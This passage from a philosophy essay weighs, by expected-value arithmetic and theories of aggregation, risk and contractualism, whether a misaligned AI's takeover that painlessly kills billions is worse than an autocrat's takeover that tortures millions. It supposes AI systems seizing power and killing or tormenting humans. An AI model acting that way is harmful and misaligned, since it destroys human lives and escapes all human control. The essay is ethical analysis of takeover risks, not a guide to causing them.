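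The prospect of prison camps under an autocrat isn't enough reason to prefer the indifferent AI. Fates worse than death would justify that preference only if they were extremely severe, lasted much longer than ordinary lives, or affected a larger share of humanity than any camp system has. They could justify it more easily if fewer people died under the AI or if ordinary survivors had worse lives under the autocrat.

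### The effect on the decision to launch

The same fates matter less to Bostrom's original choice, because launching superintelligence offers a chance of 1,400 good years. Suppose, for illustration, that launching has a 70% chance of going well, a 20% chance of leading to the indifferent AI's takeover and a 10% chance of leading to the autocrat's. The good outcome alone adds 980 QALYs to the average for launching, compared with 40 for never launching.

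Suppose also that this autocrat kills 5% of people and makes everyone else suffer for 1,400 years at a severity of 1. The 10% chance of his rule then subtracts 133 QALYs. Launching is still worth about 849 QALYs, more than 20 times as much as not launching. If the severity is 10, the same chance subtracts 1,330 QALYs, and launching is worth −348.

With *s* at 10, launching stops being worthwhile once the autocrat would do this to more than about two-thirds of living people. This threshold is very high because, in this calculation, a good chance of an enormously long life makes up for a small chance of enormously long torment. Many people would refuse that gamble regardless of its average outcome.

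## Whether the harms should be added up at all

People can refuse that gamble without making an arithmetic mistake. An expected-value calculation assumes that harms to different people can be added up, that enough good can make up for any amount of suffering, and that a tiny chance of a vast harm should get full weight. Someone could reject any of these assumptions.

Suppose a misaligned AI painlessly kills half of living people and leaves the rest alone, while an autocrat kills hardly anyone but has one person in a thousand tortured for life. The AI kills four billion people and the autocrat tortures eight million, so there are 500 deaths for each torture victim. If ordinary survivors live for 40 more years at a quality weight of 0.5, as in the previous section, each death loses 20 QALYs and 500 deaths lose 10,000. Under simple addition, the autocrat is worse only if each year of torture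 is as bad as about 250 years of full health are good.

Other ways of judging the same case give different answers.

| How to judge the harms | Which takeover is worse |
|---|---|
| Add up every harm | The AI's, unless a lifetime of torture is worse than 500 deaths |
| Add up only the harms that are close in seriousness to the worst one | Probably the AI's, if death is close enough to lifelong torture; otherwise the autocrat's |
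| Put extreme suffering before everything else | The autocrat's, unless the AI's killing also causes extreme suffering |
| Compare each person's prospects when nobody knows who the victims will be | The AI's |
| Compare each person's prospects when everyone knows who is in danger | The autocrat's |
| Compare what actually happens to the worst-off person | The autocrat's |

The two rows about prospects assume that torture has a severity of 10.

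### Adding up harms to different people

The philosopher John Taurek denied that the number of victims matters. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, describes Taurek's best-known example. Five people each need a fifth of a supply of medicine to survive, while a sixth, David, needs all of it. Saving the five is better for each of them but worse for David. Taurek argued that five deaths are not worse than one for any person, so there is no sense in which they are worse overall.

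Taurek's argument has some merit, since nobody experiences four billion deaths. But few people will accept its implication that if one AI would kill four billion people and another would kill four thousand different people, neither takeover is worse.

Someone could instead compare people one at a time and give priority to whoever has the most at stake. A person facing lifelong torture has more at stake than any one person facing death. On this view, the autocrat's takeover would be worse than the AI's even if he tortured only one prisoner and the AI killed billions.

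Limited aggregation is a compromise between this view and simple addition. T. M. Scanlon suggested in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that many lesser harms can outweigh a greater one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) developed the idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Under this rule, a rescuer finds the person with the most at stake, ignores everyone whose potential loss is too small by comparison, and adds up the remaining potential losses.

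Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with Which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people. Of these, 64% said that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could be more important than saving one young adult's life, but that preventing any number of mild headaches could not. Another 31% said that neither could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, was not representative.

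Voorhoeve offers a test that could be used to judge whether death is close enough to lifelong torture to be weighed against it. A lesser harm counts against a greater one if a person could permissibly save herself from the lesser harm instead of saving a stranger from the greater one. For example, someone with the only dose of a drug may use it to avoid paraplegia, even if a stranger will die without it, but she may not use it to cure her headache.

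Now suppose a woman can escape execution or save a stranger from a lifetime of torture, but not both. It would be heroic of her to die for the stranger, but most people would not think she had to. Death therefore seems to pass the test. If so, the four billion deaths count, and 500 deaths for each torture victim are probably enough to make the AI's takeover worse.

The answer is less clear if she has only a day left to live, or if the stranger would suffer for 1,400 years. At some point, refusing to give up her life might become selfish. If so, the deaths of people with very little time left might not count when weighed against the worst kinds of torture. But most of the AI's victims would lose decades, so this exception would not change the result for 40-year torture.

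Critics object that limited aggregation makes choices depend on options nobody will take. Suppose that losing a finger is serious enough to count against paraplegia but not against death. A rescuer who can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger might have to save the billion. If she discovers that she could instead save one person from death, the fingers no longer count, and she must save the thousand from paraplegia, even though this leaves the one person to die.

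Voorhoeve replies that promises work similarly. You may keep your spare room empty instead of housing a refugee. But if you have promised the room to a friend, you may not refuse him merely to keep your privacy, though you may give the room to the refugee. The promise rules out keeping the room empty for privacy, even if you end up housing the refugee instead of your friend.

This reply is more convincing for rescues than for takeovers that nobody chooses. It would be strange if a killing spree became worse than mass repression just because a third takeover, involving torture, was also possible. But someone deciding between work on coup prevention and work on AI alignment is choosing whom to try to save, so the rule might still apply to her.

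The rule can also lead to circular choices. In the example above, the fingers outweigh the paraplegias, which outweigh the death, but the death outweighs the fingers. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems this causes. Patrick Tomlin has raised other objections about consistency, and Mann replies to them in *The relevance view*. The dispute is unresolved, but simple addition is awkward too, because it implies that preventing enough headaches is more important than saving a life.

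### Can enough good outweigh any suffering?

Some philosophers think extreme suffering is so bad that no amount of good can make up for it. Jamie Mayerfeld argued in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999) that lifelong bliss for any number of people could not justify letting one person be tortured for life. Magnus Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) argues that reducing extreme suffering should have priority over creating happiness.

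A suffering-focused view need not go this far. It might give suffering several times as much weight as happiness, which would raise the severity in the earlier formula but leave the method the same. A threshold view, by contrast, allows ordinary trade-offs, such as a painful operation that leads to years of good health, but holds that no amount of good can outweigh suffering beyond a certain intensity.

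On a threshold view, no amount of good can outweigh a lifetime of torture, so losing any amount of good through painless deaths can't be worse than the torture. The autocrat's takeover is therefore worse on this view, however many people the AI painlessly kills.

The answer could change if the AI's victims did not die painlessly. If one in 500 of them spent their last hours in agony, eight million people would pass the threshold, as many as under the autocrat, though for a much shorter time. Grief could also be unbearable for some of the four billion survivors.

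The usual objection is that this view would permit killing everyone to spare one victim. R. N. Smart raised a similar problem in 1958 by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. If preventing suffering is all that matters, it seems the ruler should use the weapon.

One reply from defenders is that people have duties besides preventing suffering. Mayerfeld holds that other moral considerations can limit the duty to relieve suffering, and a duty not to kill innocent people could forbid the ruler to use his weapon. Vinding also argues that an attempt to destroy the world would probably fail and cause terrible suffering. Simon Knutsson argues in *The World Destruction Argument* (2019) that ordinary utilitarianism has a similar problem, because it could require killing everyone to replace them with happier beings.

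These are good replies to the claim that suffering-focused people should try to end the world, but they don't settle which takeover to hope for. A person who would never kill anyone might still have to hope that an AI painlessly killed all eight billion people instead of letting an autocrat torture one prisoner for life. A defender can accept this, and might add that we find it hard to believe only because we can't imagine the prisoner's suffering vividly enough, but most of the eight billion would presumably disagree.

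Threshold views also face a problem at the boundary. Suppose eight billion people suffer just below the threshold for 40 years, while one person suffers just above it for an hour. Threshold views imply that the hour is worse, which is very hard to believe. A defender could say that the threshold is blurred, or that it is the point at which the victim would accept anything to make the pain stop. Either reply would make the threshold less arbitrary, but wouldn't explain why one person's hour above it should matter more than everyone else's 40 years.

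The view is most persuasive when the alternative to torture is more pleasure for people who are already doing well, and less persuasive when the alternative is billions of deaths. Someone can refuse to let one person be tortured for everyone else's entertainment and still think the AI's takeover is worse than the autocrat's.

### Very small chances

Daniel Kokotajlo informally estimated the chance of a catastrophe from an AI with reversed goals at 1 in 30,000. Suppose the AI in the example has that chance of tormenting all eight billion people instead of killing half of them. The expected number of torture victims is then about 267,000, a thirtieth of the autocrat's eight million. But if the AI's victims would suffer for more than 1,200 years and the autocrat's for 40, the expected suffering is greater under the AI. Someone who cared only about suffering would then have to fear the AI more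 because of an outcome that almost certainly won't happen.

Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his reasons comes from the St Petersburg game, in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands tails and doubles the prize each time it lands heads. The average prize is infinite, so someone who cared only about averages should give up everything she owns to play, even though she would almost certainly end up poor.

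Monton also points out that we live only once, and not for long. A gamble with a tiny chance of success might bring a net benefit when averaged over billions of lifetimes, but almost nobody who takes it will benefit. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts that this looks like a good reason to ignore tiny chances in decisions about one's own life. He thinks it is a weaker reason in moral decisions, because countless people make those and some of their unlikely gambles will succeed. But living people can't expect to go through many takeovers of the world, so Monton's argument still has some force here.

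Wilkinson defends what he calls fanaticism, the view that for any tiny probability and any modest good, some prize is so large that having that probability of winning it is better than getting the modest good for certain. He admits that this seems absurd, but thinks we shouldn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance.

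One argument for fanaticism goes in small steps. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 99.9999% seems better than saving one life for certain, and saving vastly more lives with a very slightly lower probability seems better still. After about 10.3 million such steps, the probability is below 1 in 30,000. If each option is better than the one before, this last option must be better than saving one life for certain.

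The same reasoning works for suffering, but there are only eight billion living people. Once all of them are included, each further step has to make their suffering longer or worse. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how bad one person's life can be could therefore reject one of these steps. Wilkinson concedes that rejecting a step may seem worth it to avoid fanaticism, but he gives further arguments, including that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, he defends a version of this argument against recent objections.

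Ignoring small chances also has more immediate problems. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that it makes people indifferent between a small risk of something bad and the same risk of something much worse. Someone who ignored a 1 in 30,000 chance would not care whether it was a chance of a painless death or of centuries of torture. She would also see no benefit in reducing the risk to 1 in 30 million.

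### Where to draw the line

*Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives three proposed thresholds below which a probability is small enough to ignore. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people usually ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason, and Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion.

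The table applies these thresholds to Kokotajlo's estimate and to both ends of its tenfold margin.

| Threshold | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | Count it | Ignore it | Ignore it |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | Count it | Count it | Ignore it |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | Count it | Count it | Count it |

Monton thinks the threshold is subjective within reason, so he need not object to someone else's choice. But even the lowest figure is far too high to ignore under the threshold he suggests. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 seems too high for a catastrophe, because a daily risk of that size adds up to more than 3% over a year. A man who ignores it on any given day may still sensibly buy life insurance.

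The answer also depends on how people describe the risk. If a misaligned AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening, Kokotajlo's figure rises to 1 in 3,000 once it has happened. Buffon would therefore ignore the danger before the takeover and count it afterwards, although the AI is the same.

Pruss (2022) gives a simpler example, a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each possible result is so unlikely that someone who ignored every small probability would ignore them all. Similarly, an AI might torment people because of reversed goals, threats, a near miss or its experiments. The probability of each could be small enough to ignore, while the probability that at least one of them happens is too large to ignore.

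A different reason to doubt the estimate is that nobody really knows the probability. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as the chance of winning a fair lottery, from low degrees of belief that reflect our uncertainty about the world. Kokotajlo's estimate is of the second sort, which is a good reason not to rely on it heavily. But the true risk could be higher or lower than the estimate, so treating it as zero would be a mistake unless we had reason to think the estimate was much too high.

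According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney thinks sceptics should accept a middle position, on which reason requires neither fanaticism nor its rejection. That seems sensible for probabilities of 1 in a quadrillion. A risk of 1 in 30,000 is large enough to take seriously, but this guess is too rough to settle which takeover is worse.

### Lives without limit

Online discussions of AI raise another difficulty with vast harms. If every extra happy year counts as much as the last, and copies of people would continue their lives, the best future for living people might use most of the reachable universe to run happy copies of them. Even a small chance of this would outweigh almost everything else that could happen to them. Hardly anyone who says they care about living people means this. They usually mean that people should have long, good lives, and that more years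 matter less after that.

The same reasoning applies to suffering. The autocrat's eight million victims suffer for a total of 320 million years. A single emulation of one prisoner, running a million times faster than a human brain, would experience as many years of suffering in 320 calendar years. If the emulation continues her life and every year counts equally, tormenting that one person is as bad as tormenting the other eight million.

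Someone could avoid both conclusions by limiting how much any one life can count. But a limit on suffering means that after enough years of torture, another year makes almost no difference. This is much harder to accept than the idea that someone who has lived 10,000 happy years gains little from one more. If people limit only the value of happiness, they end up with a suffering-focused view, because very long suffering will eventually outweigh any number of good years in the same life.

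### Prospects or outcomes

Contractualists such as Scanlon think that people should act on principles they could justify to each person affected. They disagree about whether to justify a risky action by each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by what eventually happens to them (*ex post*).

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the *ex ante* approach. Suppose a vaccine would save every child from going deaf but would kill one child in a million. Beforehand, the vaccine is a good bet for every child, so it is easy to justify to all of them. An *ex post* contractualist has to consider the child who will die, who has more to lose than any child who would go deaf. *The Luckless and the Doomed* acknowledges that the *ex post* approach therefore seems to forbid many useful activities, but argues that it remains a live option.

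In the example of the two takeovers, suppose nobody knows who the victims will be. Everyone has a 50% chance of dying under the AI and a 0.1% chance of lifelong torture under the autocrat. If torture has a severity of 10, each person's prospects are worth 10 QALYs under the AI and about 19.6 under the autocrat. Everyone has reason to prefer the autocrat, so no one has a complaint to weigh against anyone else's.

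But an autocrat would probably not choose his victims at random. Suppose he hates 16 million known dissidents and will torture half of them. The number of victims is still eight million, but each dissident can now expect −190 QALYs under him, 200 fewer than under the AI. Everyone else can expect only 10 QALYs more under him than under the AI. If the strongest individual claim decides the matter, the dissidents' claim prevails, although they are only 0.2% of living people.

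Under the *ex ante* approach, the right choice can therefore change when people learn who is in danger, even if the number of victims stays the same. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes using objective risks, which don't depend on what people know. If the autocrat has already decided whom he hates, those people are in danger whether or not anyone has seen his list, so using objective risks would favor the dissidents even while nobody knew who was on it.

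The *ex post* approach doesn't require a list. On this approach, the autocrat's takeover is worse because someone will be tortured for life if he wins, and nobody will suffer as badly if the AI wins. Unless the approach also allows some adding up, this holds even if he tortures one person and the AI kills seven billion.

Korbinian Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that judging by people's prospects (the *ex ante* approach) has implications many contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge by outcomes. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the *ex ante* approach can't explain why people who are eventually harmed should be compensated. A prisoner in her twentieth year of torture would get little comfort from knowing that she had once been very unlikely to be tortured.

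Someone who has no idea whether she would be a victim can reasonably consider her own prospects when deciding which takeover she would rather face. She has less right to rely on her own prospects when deciding for other people, particularly if she knows that the autocrat hates them but not her.
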